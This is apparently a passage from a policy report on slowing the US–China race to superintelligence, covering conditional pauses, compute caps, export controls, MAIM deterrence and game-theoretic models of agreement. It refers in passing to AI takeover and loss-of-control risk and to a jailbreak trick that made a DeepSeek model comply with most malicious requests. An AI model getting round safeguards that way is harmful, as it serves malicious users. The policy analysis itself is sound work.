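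Opponents of one-sided restraint reply that a lead is most valuable at the end. A country that is nine months ahead when its models become dangerous can stop for several months to make them safe. If it has already used up that lead, it must either take the risk or let its rival go first. On this view, the copying effect does not help much, because it slows China mostly at the beginning, when time matters less.

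The reply assumes that the rival will not slow down. A participant in one online debate described three ways this could be wrong. The rival might gain a large enough lead to be careful, it might feel less hurried and pause too, or it might slow down because it had been copying the leader. The person defending the reply thought the first two possible but unlikely and granted some truth in the third, but still expected the gap to shrink.

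A forum writer in another debate claimed that anyone who opposes a one-sided American pause has to believe four things:

- Solving alignment is basically easy.
- Frontier developers outside the United States are not interested in safety.
- Those developers would quickly catch up.
- They would be very unlikely to slow down in response, either voluntarily or under American pressure.

The writer thought that only the claim about catching up was more or less true, so all four claims were unlikely to hold together. The opponent in the debate rightly denied having to believe all four. Someone who thinks alignment is hard, but that a few months of careful work at the end could make the difference, has a good reason to save the lead for that work. Someone can also think that Chinese developers care about safety and still doubt that they would stop when they were about to overtake. The list is still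 useful, because opponents do need the claim about catching up and some version of the claim that China would not slow down in response.

A government can limit the harm from being wrong by making its pause conditional, as Keep the Future Human proposes. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a version in which a company stops capability research, moves its staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if nobody else pauses. Lifland's group would like the United States to do something similar, pausing AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that it was serious, and then trying hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, but as slowly as it could without losing. Irving warns, though, that the evidence about whether others are responding will be ambiguous, and that companies do not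 usually act on ambiguous evidence. A government would have the same trouble deciding when China had refused.

Parrack argues instead that the United States should measure its lead in compute rather than in months of research. China could erase a research lead of a few months almost immediately by stealing a model's weights, but it would need years to close the American lead in compute, which is about nine to one. (Epoch AI's customs data suggest about seven to one.) As AI does more of the research, the speed of research depends increasingly on compute. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart and could do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. It could therefore give up part of its lead, matching China's speed with a fraction of its chips and using the rest for safety and security.

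This is the best argument that the United States has room to slow down, but it has weaknesses. China might pool its compute in one project while American companies keep theirs separate, and the ratio depends on export controls continuing to work. The argument also supports slowing down more than stopping, because a large stock of chips speeds up research only if researchers are allowed to use it.

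### How much time would domestic limits buy?

Anthropic has tried some of this on itself. It postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January, and may extend the delay. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company wants the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no incident prompted the decision. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research aimed at improving future ones.

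Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", since American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic may lose its place in the market in six weeks, but the delay does much less to postpone dangerous AI because the company's other research continues.

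Other measures look more effective. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long a waiting period would delay superintelligence. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) roughly estimates the effect of capping the share of compute that companies may spend on making AI more capable. In its example, a company spends 64% of its compute that way before the cap, then moves most of that share to serving customers and to safety.

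| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run postponed by six weeks | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI takes over AI research | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
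| 60–90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 | About a year to the intelligence explosion | Larsen and Dean |

A waiting period achieves fairly little because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The cap achieves more because it takes away most of the chips they need for experiments.

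These figures all come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. The project expects AI to automate AI research very soon, and Kokotajlo's median date for this is May 2027. If automation takes much longer, the delays could be quite different.

Anthropic's two or three days are also a poor guide to what a national rule would do. Anthropic postponed one stage of one generation of models while its competitors kept training, and the date at which dangerous AI arrives depends on whoever gets there first. Chinese developers could also still copy from OpenAI and Google. A law could limit all capabilities research at every frontier company for years, which could achieve far more than Anthropic's delay. But a company can define its pause to suit its own teams, as Irving points out, while a law has to be written for rivals who will look for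 loopholes, so a badly drafted one might achieve little.

If a cap worked as well as Larsen and Dean estimate, it would raise the same problem as Amodei's numbers, because a year's delay is longer than the three to nine months by which American models seem to lead. Larsen and Dean think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable, such as Plan A or MIRI's treaty. Lifland likewise thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and therefore probably an agreement with China. Amodei, however, writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Domestic rules might be nearly enough if he is right about how quickly alignment can advance, but if Lifland is right, they are useful mainly as preparation for a deal with China.

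Many people inside the companies also want more than domestic rules. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

### What governments have done so far

The heads of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026. Amodei writes that it advocated industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. The accord may make evaluators normal, but it is voluntary, so the government cannot use it to stop a company that changes its mind.

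Congress has done less. One bill has failed to pass the Senate. Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation for the Congress that meets in January 2027, but the president would still have to sign it. Amodei wants any federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes letting companies escape liability merely by complying with it. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

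States have passed binding laws. The Paypers (2026), in *New York RAISE Act*, describes three of them:

- **California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers.
- **New York's RAISE Act** takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.
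- **Illinois's SB 315**, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, adds that it will require yearly independent audits from 2028, the first state law to do so.

The European Union can do more to a company that breaks its rules. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*). Losing European customers would hurt an American developer, but the developer could still train the model in the United States and use it there, including to build the next one.

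These laws show that a government can demand information from its own developers without waiting for China. But none of them limits how capable a model may become or how fast a company may improve it, so they are little evidence that a government will make its developers slow down. The closest American precedent for doing so is the order that stopped the deployment of a Claude model, and even that order did not limit training.

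A new California bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which Senator Josh Becker introduced on 8 December, would go further. It would cap the share of compute that the largest developers use for frontier research and make them wait before using a new model for that research (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Analyzing SB 27*). Both rules would start on 1 April 2027. They would bind developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, about half of GPT-4's estimated total.

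Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsors, think it might gain a year if all goes very well. But the bill does not yet say how high the cap would be or how long the wait would last. It also exempts models below 10^25 FLOP. Algorithms have improved so much that a new model under that limit may already be better at research than the older, larger models that the wait would allow. Independent checks on companies' compute reports would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap.

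## The case for keeping the lead instead of seeking agreement

A cap on research like the one in the California bill would shrink the American lead over China. Others think the United States should instead protect its lead, mainly by keeping advanced chips from China, and refuse any treaty that limits American developers.

### The case against a treaty

In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that a treaty would bind only the countries that keep their word. States cheat when their security or prosperity is at stake, they write, and safety agreements will never bind authoritarian ones. They argue that the United States has the most to lose because it leads, and its rivals could catch up or overtake it while it complied. China is already building data centres and telecoms networks across the Global South, and they expect Beijing to decide how AI develops if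 American companies hold back. They favour talks between governments but think it would be foolish for the United States to accept binding limits.

They also doubt that anyone could check compliance. Nuclear inspectors look for materials that are scarce, expensive and hard to move. They argue that AI inspectors would need deep access to models, data and code, which competitors would never grant. They also expect more and more countries and companies to be able to afford advanced training. Treaty advocates would have inspectors count chips instead. Supporters of export controls can't easily object, because if chips are scarce enough to withhold from China, inspectors can probably count them.

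McBride and Thierer also think people exaggerate the danger. In January 2025 they wrote that AI was unlikely to create new chemical, biological or nuclear threats. If they are right, a treaty would give up a lot to prevent very little. The hacking incidents of 2026 have made it harder to dismiss the risk of losing control of AI, but they aren't evidence about biological or nuclear weapons.

Some people take the danger of advanced AI seriously and still want the United States to stay ahead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that dictators have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, and that powerful AI could do that work for them. Frontier AI could also determine which country has the strongest military. The paper adds that a close race is bad for safety, because companies with a rival just behind them release models with less testing, and governments hesitate to regulate.

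Anthropic also argues that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. As of 2025, only three of the 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. When US government testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

Anthropic wants the United States to be 12 to 24 months ahead of China by 2028. It supports safety talks with Chinese experts and thinks they would go better if the United States were far ahead. It therefore sees the lead partly as a way to get Chinese cooperation, whereas McBride and Thierer see it as a substitute for a treaty. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and would profit from the controls it recommends, so its evidence deserves extra checking.

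The Trump administration also talks about AI mainly in terms of leadership. When it tightened chip controls in November 2026, the Commerce Department called the United States "the global leader in advanced computing and super intelligence technology" ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). According to *US moves to block China’s remote access to AI chips* (2026), the department wants the world to adopt American technology without letting others use it to threaten American security. This makes American leadership the goal, though it does not rule out a treaty.

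### How denial works

The main advantage of denial over a treaty is that it does not require the rival's agreement. The United States announced its November rule in the same week that Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping. Denial still requires allies to agree, because no single country controls the whole chip supply chain.

Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told the Senate which parts of that chain matter most. Chhabra heads national security at Anthropic, whose *2028* paper adds memory to the list:

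| Part of the supply chain | Who controls it | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | American companies, above all Nvidia | The best American chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones in late 2025 |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC, mostly in Taiwan | Chinese factories struggle to make advanced chips in large numbers |
| Extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML in the Netherlands | China cannot legally buy them |
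| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | Companies in the United States and allied countries | China cannot make it at scale |

Under the controls, a company that wants to send an advanced chip or chip-making tool to China must ask the Commerce Department for a licence, which the department can refuse. The first Trump administration pressed the Netherlands to withhold ASML's most advanced machines from China, and in October 2022 the Biden administration extended the American controls to many more chips and tools.

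Until November 2026 these rules covered the sale of chips but not the rental of computing time, so a Chinese company could train its models in a data centre abroad. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models this way in Southeast Asia.

The new rule took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that the rule restricts exports to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing power to companies based in countries under American arms embargoes, including China. Exporters now also need licences to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Exporters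 and data centres must also find out who owns and controls their customers. The rule is too new for anyone to know how well this works.

### How well have the controls worked?

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2025. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion in servers to China. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, describes four federal cases in which smugglers used shell companies and false paperwork, and notes that the agency policing the trade has little money.

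The largest case may be Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company. Johnson reports that it made deals worth $12 billion for Nvidia chips and that some of those chips may have gone to China. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls* (December 2026) described the total scale of shipments to China as still unknown.

Washington has also let some chips through deliberately. In December 2025 Chhabra urged it not to sell China the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip one generation behind the best. Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, reports that the Commerce Department approved H200 sales to a Chinese firm whose Beijing office looked empty and whose owners had links to a fund on the department's blacklist. Denying China chips doesn't require China's agreement, but it does require Washington to keep refusing sales, and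 the administration is divided over how tightly to control them.

Even with these leaks, China remains far behind in compute. Anthropic says executives at top Chinese laboratories call the compute shortage one of their main constraints and blame the controls for it. But the gap in models is much smaller than the gap in chips.

Anthropic attributes the small gap between American and Chinese models largely to smuggling, rented compute and distillation. If that is correct, better enforcement could widen the gap considerably, but it will achieve less if the gap is small because Chinese engineers are good at building models with less compute.

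### Does denial buy time for safety?

Anthropic cites a study estimating that, under stricter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling threefold a year, then by a rough calculation China could match current American models in a little over two years. It would take less time if China's stock of chips grew, and more if the United States kept its best algorithms secret. So Anthropic's hope of a 12-to-24-month lead is plausible, but the controls would probably not hold China back for decades.

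That time helps only if American developers use it for safety. They compete mostly with one another, so a longer lead over China does little to help any one company slow down.

A longer lead would, however, make a domestic limit easier to defend. Larsen and Dean expect a 15% cap on capabilities research to cause a year's delay, which is longer than the present American lead but would fit within a lead of 12 to 24 months. Denial is therefore most useful for safety when the government also limits its own companies, which could otherwise use the extra time to keep racing one another.

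Critics argue that denying China chips makes it try harder to build its own. Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 plan and its national chip fund years before the main controls. That shows Beijing already wanted its own chips, but the controls may still have made it try harder. Mills reports that Nvidia's share of China's market for AI servers fell from about 95% in 2022 to 55% in 2025, while Chinese chipmakers reached 41%.

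The export controls have probably helped Chinese chipmakers win customers sooner, but so far they have deprived China of more compute than its own industry can replace. An analysis that Anthropic cites forecasts that Huawei's AI chips will provide 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

A country that expects to lose a race might also use force. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that a capability gap of several months could lead to strikes on a rival's AI infrastructure. The Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war* describes a paper in which Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman conclude that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating because it makes both great-power war and loss of control more likely.

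### Deterrence by threatening a rival's project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, would turn this fear into a form of deterrence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and it works like this:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could dominate every other state, or could lose control of it and endanger them all.
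2. Its rivals could not trust a promise to use it peacefully, so they would disable the project before it succeeded.
3. Every great power knows this, so none tries to dominate.

The name MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction) recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a state acts before its rival's AI project succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a moratorium on AI development and instead combine deterrence with chip controls and continued competition.

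Anthropic wants a lead of up to two years, but Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MAIM, expect great powers to refuse to fall far behind. If that expectation is right, a very successful policy of denial could provoke the attack that MAIM is meant to prevent.

Critics say it is unclear what would justify an attack. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has an obvious trigger, a nuclear attack, and that AI development has nothing like it. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing AI research with no human involvement.

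MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that automation increases gradually, so a country could advance in steps too small to justify a response. By the time it had clearly crossed a red line, it might be too late to respond. A participant in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) similarly said that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it matches the danger.

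Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that deterrence can work without exact red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has tested the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect fully automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which they think leaves time to respond. But AI already helps people develop its successors faster, and a foreign government would find it very hard to tell when that work became fully automated.

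A government that can't see a rival's progress clearly might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that computing power, chips and data centres are unreliable signs of progress, because a breakthrough may come from a new algorithm, model design or way of learning from data. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. Spying adds to the problem, because a spy who can watch a rival's project can usually steal from it too.

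Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of attack will persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular because the threat depends on knowing what the rival is doing, and the inspections are supposed to provide that knowledge. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies already spy on AI projects, so deterrence can begin with spying and add inspections later. This answer is reasonable for very large projects but doesn't help much with a sudden advance in algorithms.

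In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr writes that neither great power could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. A threat to strike them is therefore not credible, and trying to make it credible could lead to "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race itself creates these dangers, and that clear warnings and gradual responses would reduce them. They are right that states would fear a rival's superintelligence whether or not anyone adopted MAIM. But a declared policy would pressure leaders to act on uncertain evidence, since backing down would make later threats less believable. Under MAIM, states are also supposed to avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a major escalation, which may conflict with protecting model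 weights from thieves.

Deterrence might only slow AI down. MIRI reports that players in war games often sabotaged each other's projects, which delayed both sides without stopping either. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also predicts a slowdown rather than a halt, though it describes a slowdown on both sides as a benefit. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence.

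Some RAND researchers would rather make countries harder to hurt. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to invest in cyber defence and disaster recovery. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) sets out a similar strategy for the United States to avoid strategic disaster however AI develops, without trying to win the race or slow it. Mazarr's version relies on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that no country suddenly gains an overwhelming advantage. It would be a sensible way to reduce the risk of war, but it offers little protection if superintelligence can escape control and kill everyone.

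MIRI suggests drawing red lines much earlier, such as at producing advanced chips or gathering enough of them to train frontier models. Governments could monitor these activities more easily. But a rule that stops both powers from gathering chips, with inspections and a penalty for breaking it, is close to a treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say the more stable forms of MAIM include verification and enforcement.

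### What nuclear history suggests about coercion

Governments have used pressure and force to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, with very different results.

South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, as the United States was withdrawing some of its troops from the country. When South Korea arranged to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium, the United States threatened the security relationship and the financing of a nuclear power station. South Korea cancelled the purchase in early 1976.

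In the mid-1970s, American officials also made Taiwan promise to stop sensitive nuclear work. Taiwan secretly resumed some of it in the 1980s. In January 1988 a senior nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA left for the United States, and Washington then forced Taiwan to shut down a reactor that could have supplied plutonium. Both governments depended on American protection, so Washington could threaten to withdraw it. Even with that leverage, Washington needed an informant inside the programme to expose Taiwan's second attempt.

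In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it had started operating. Iraq could do little to retaliate, but Saddam Hussein put more resources into a secret programme to enrich uranium, which continued until the 1991 Gulf War. Historians still disagree about whether the strike delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Iraq pursue one more seriously.

The closest comparison is the American decision in 1963 and 1964 about whether to cripple China's nuclear programme, an episode Hendrycks and colleagues mention. In July 1963 President Kennedy had an envoy ask whether the Soviet Union would help to stop China, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was not interested. State Department analysts later concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack. In September 1964 President Johnson and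 his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack by the United States alone.

China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964. American intelligence analysts had thought a test more likely after the end of the year, and they had expected a plutonium bomb, but it used uranium. An attack based on their intelligence might have hit the wrong facilities.

Coercion worked best against governments that relied on the United States. Iraq was weak but independent, and force destroyed a reactor there without ending the government's ambition to build a bomb. The United States did not try to stop China's nuclear program by force, although it had thousands of nuclear weapons and China had none. China now has hundreds and does not depend on American protection, and Washington has already used much of its leverage over chips.

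A defender of MAIM could reply that American officials tolerated a Chinese bomb in 1964 but might not accept a Chinese superintelligence that they expected to defeat or kill them. This makes an attack more likely but doesn't improve its chances of success, and China could still retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran is far weaker than China and has no nuclear weapons. Coercion might help the United States and China enforce an agreement against smaller countries, but it is a poor substitute for China's consent.

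### Can a coalition of democracies contain the risk?

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei prefers a coalition of democracies that share chips with one another, withhold them from rivals and coordinate their safety rules. Members would get access to AI's benefits and help each other with defence, which would give other countries reasons to join. He hopes the whole world will join eventually, but says the coalition would be worth having even if some regimes stay outside, because democracies would be better able to contain them.

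An obvious objection to keeping the lead is that superintelligence could be just as dangerous if someone outside the coalition built it. Denying outsiders compute could delay that, but would become less effective as compute requirements fell. If the coalition stopped at some level of capability, China could eventually pass it, but continuing in order to stay ahead would make the coalition's own members the first to take the risk.

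The coalition could still do a lot about the danger from its own developers by requiring tests and limiting research in every member country, so that companies could not escape the rules by moving from one to another. A longer lead would let members keep those limits in place for longer before China caught up. But Amodei's later three-step plan ends with an attempt to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, because a coalition that leaves China out can only postpone the danger from Chinese AI.

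## Whether the interests of the two powers allow an agreement

An agreement with China is possible only if both powers would gain from it. Many people doubt that they would, because they see the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Both sides would then break an agreement unless cheating carried a penalty. Others see the race as an assurance game, in which each side would rather stop if it could be confident that the other would too. Both would then want to keep an agreement, and the difficulty would be trusting each other to do so.

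### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

The usual example of an assurance game is Rousseau's stag hunt, which the political scientist Robert Jervis applied to relations between states in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Hunters who work together catch a stag and eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets a smaller meal and the others get nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, but a hunter who expects someone else to leave will chase a rabbit himself.

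In both games, each side does worst when it cooperates and the other cheats, and next worst when both cheat. In a stag hunt, each side does best when both cooperate, but in a prisoner's dilemma it does best when it cheats and the other cooperates.

Jervis thought that states fail to cooperate mainly because they fear being exploited. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. Officials may also fail to consider cooperation. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memo about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo compared Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, and concluded that Britain should build. It did not mention the possibility that neither would. *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (2026) satirises a similar omission in an imaginary argument, where one speaker proposes a mutual pause and the other keeps objecting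 to a unilateral pause.

### A worked example

Suppose each state either races to build superintelligence or holds back. Winning is worth 100, losing 0, mutual restraint 60 to each state, and a catastrophe −100 to each. If either state races, a catastrophe occurs with probability q. If there is no catastrophe, a state that races alone wins, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning.

These numbers are purely illustrative. Nobody knows the real values, and other numbers can give other answers.

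| What happens | Value to the state | At q = 0.1 | At q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| It races and its rival holds | 100 − 200q | 80 | 40 |
| Both race | 50 − 150q | 35 | 5 |
| It holds and its rival races | −100q | −10 | −30 |

At q = 0.1, the two states face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (80 rather than 60) or races (35 rather than −10). Both therefore race and get 35, although each would get 60 if both held back.

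At q = 0.3, a state whose rival holds gets 60 by holding and only 40 by racing, so it should hold. If its rival races, it should still race. This is a stag hunt, and the game becomes one when q rises above 0.2.

Just below that point, both states would accept almost a one-in-five chance of catastrophe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that real officials might also tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

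*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an online essay, gives a general rule that the crossover depends on how much worse catastrophe is than mutual restraint, relative to how much better winning is than restraint. If the loss from catastrophe is nine times the gain from winning, the crossover is 10%, and if it is 99 times the gain, the crossover is 1%. In the example above, catastrophe is 160 worse than restraint and winning is 40 better, so the loss is four times the gain and the crossover is 20%. People who think extinction is far worse than any victory could be good can therefore prefer a deal even if they think extinction is unlikely.

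The value of winning matters just as much. If winning is worth 150 instead of 100, the crossover rises from 0.2 to 0.36. Below about 0.09, each state would prefer racing the other to mutual restraint. Game theorists call this a deadlock, and inspections cannot resolve it because neither side wants the deal.

Inspection can help in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose inspectors catch cheating in time with probability d, after which both states race. If q = 0.1 and winning is again worth 100, a state that cheats gets 80 if it isn't caught in time and 35 if it is, an average of 80 − 45d. Once d reaches about 0.45, cheating is worth no more than the 60 it would get by keeping its promise, so restraint is stable. If winning is worth 150, d has to reach about 0.96.

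Inspectors who miss half of all cheats might therefore be good enough for some pairs of governments but not for others. The "in time" condition is also demanding, because the example assumes that the cheated state can rejoin the race on equal terms.

### What other models add

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model a race to AI that can replace people in most mental work. They find a prisoner's dilemma when the prize for coming first outweighs the shared risk, and a coordination game much like the stag hunt when it doesn't. In their model, the slower country has some chance of winning and gets something for coming second. Countries are therefore less tempted to race if second place is nearly as good as first, or if racing adds little to their chances of winning.

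Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma. They start by assuming, as many advocates of racing do, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. They argue that these same assumptions make a race so dangerous that each side should prefer mutual restraint.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defends the prisoner's dilemma as a model of AI competition between states. It measures a state's security by its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, because it treats defeat by a rival as an immediate danger and misaligned AI as a future one. By this measure, a state that slows down alone always loses security. But the measure leaves out catastrophe, so it more or less assumes the dilemma it is meant to explain. It may still describe how some officials think.

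States that deal with each other repeatedly have a reason to cooperate now, because each can punish the other's cheating later. Abraham and colleagues point out that this works less well for AI, because the interaction ends when someone succeeds. Cooperation is easier to sustain while success in the next round is unlikely and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds that risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

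Jervis recommends splitting a large exchange into small ones, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats once. That is a good argument for a staged plan, and for starting it early. A government risks fairly little by sharing information or giving notice of training runs. But leaders may not be frightened enough to act until superintelligence looks close, and by then a single undetected breach could decide the race.

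### Uneven leads

The example treats the two states as equals, but the United States is ahead. If the leader would win a mutual race 80% of the time, then at q = 0.1 that race is worth 62 to the leader and 8 to the laggard. Mutual restraint is still worth 60 to each, so the laggard strongly prefers a deal and the leader slightly prefers to race. Once q passes about 0.11, the leader prefers restraint too.

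This fits a claim in *Every Debate On Pausing AI* that China has more reason than the United States to pause because it is losing. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find nearly the opposite. They assume a 15% chance of catastrophe if the winner raced, and none if it paused. In the version where the winner takes everything and there is little doubt that superintelligence can be built, their formula gives these results for a state whose rival pauses:

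- If the two are level, each should pause when catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good.
- If the leader has an 80% chance of winning when both pause, it should pause even when catastrophe is barely worse than losing.
- The laggard in that contest should pause only when catastrophe is about 3.1 times as bad as victory is good.

The two models give different results because a pause is different in each. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses develops AI more slowly and safely, and the leader will probably still reach advanced AI first. In the worked example, restraint means that nobody reaches it. The United States therefore has more reason to accept a slowdown that preserves its lead, and China has more reason to accept a freeze that stops the United States from using that lead. Washington could see an offer to slow down as generous, while Beijing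 could see it as a request to accept defeat.

A country that is behind and has no agreement may also take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players in a simple race game took more risks when they fell behind. Governments have more to lose than players in an experiment, so this is weak evidence about China, but it is a reason not to assume that a larger American lead would make Beijing more careful.

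### Trust, bargaining and domestic politics

Even in a stag hunt, a state has to decide how far to trust its rival. At q = 0.3 in the example, holding is the better choice only if the state is at least 64% sure that its rival will hold too. If losing is worth −50 instead of 0, the state has to be about 72% sure. Fear of Chinese domination makes Americans demand more assurance, but it doesn't make them more inclined to cheat if China keeps its word.

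The two governments may also disagree about q. If Washington puts it at 0.3 and Beijing at 0.1, Washington would keep the agreement if it trusted Beijing to do the same, but Beijing would cheat unless it expected to be caught. Inspection therefore has to be good enough to deter whichever government is less worried. Each government also needs to know what the other believes, because even a frightened government will race if it thinks its rival is unconcerned.

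Jervis adds that leaders cannot bind their successors. An American president who trusts Xi Jinping today cannot know who will govern China in ten years, and Xi cannot know who will win the next American election.

The example also assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one. Suppose instead that one racer brings a 10% risk of catastrophe and two bring 50%. A mutual race is then worth −25 to each state, while a state that gives way gets −10. This is the game of chicken, in which each side tries to convince the other that it will never stop. Talk of winning no matter what might then be a bargaining tactic, though a very dangerous one if both sides use it.

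In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist James Fearon argues that states must first choose among many possible deals and then enforce the one they choose. He criticises accounts that reduce cooperation to a choice between two options. For AI, the two powers would have to agree on where to cap training, how many chips each side may keep, and who inspects whom. Both might prefer any of several deals to none and still hold out for years over which one to sign.

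A long-lasting agreement is easier to enforce, because a side that cheats has more future benefits to lose. But Fearon argues that it also gives each side more reason to hold out for better terms, since it will be bound by them for longer. MIRI's draft treaty has no end date, which may make its terms harder to agree on. A short, renewable deal might be easier to sign, though harder to enforce.

A government that wins terms too favorable to itself may also make the deal harder to enforce, because its rival has more reason to cheat. In the worked example at q = 0.1, a deal worth 45 to the rival is still better for it than a mutual race, which is worth 35. But the rival will cheat unless inspectors would catch it about 78% of the time, compared with 45% under the even deal.

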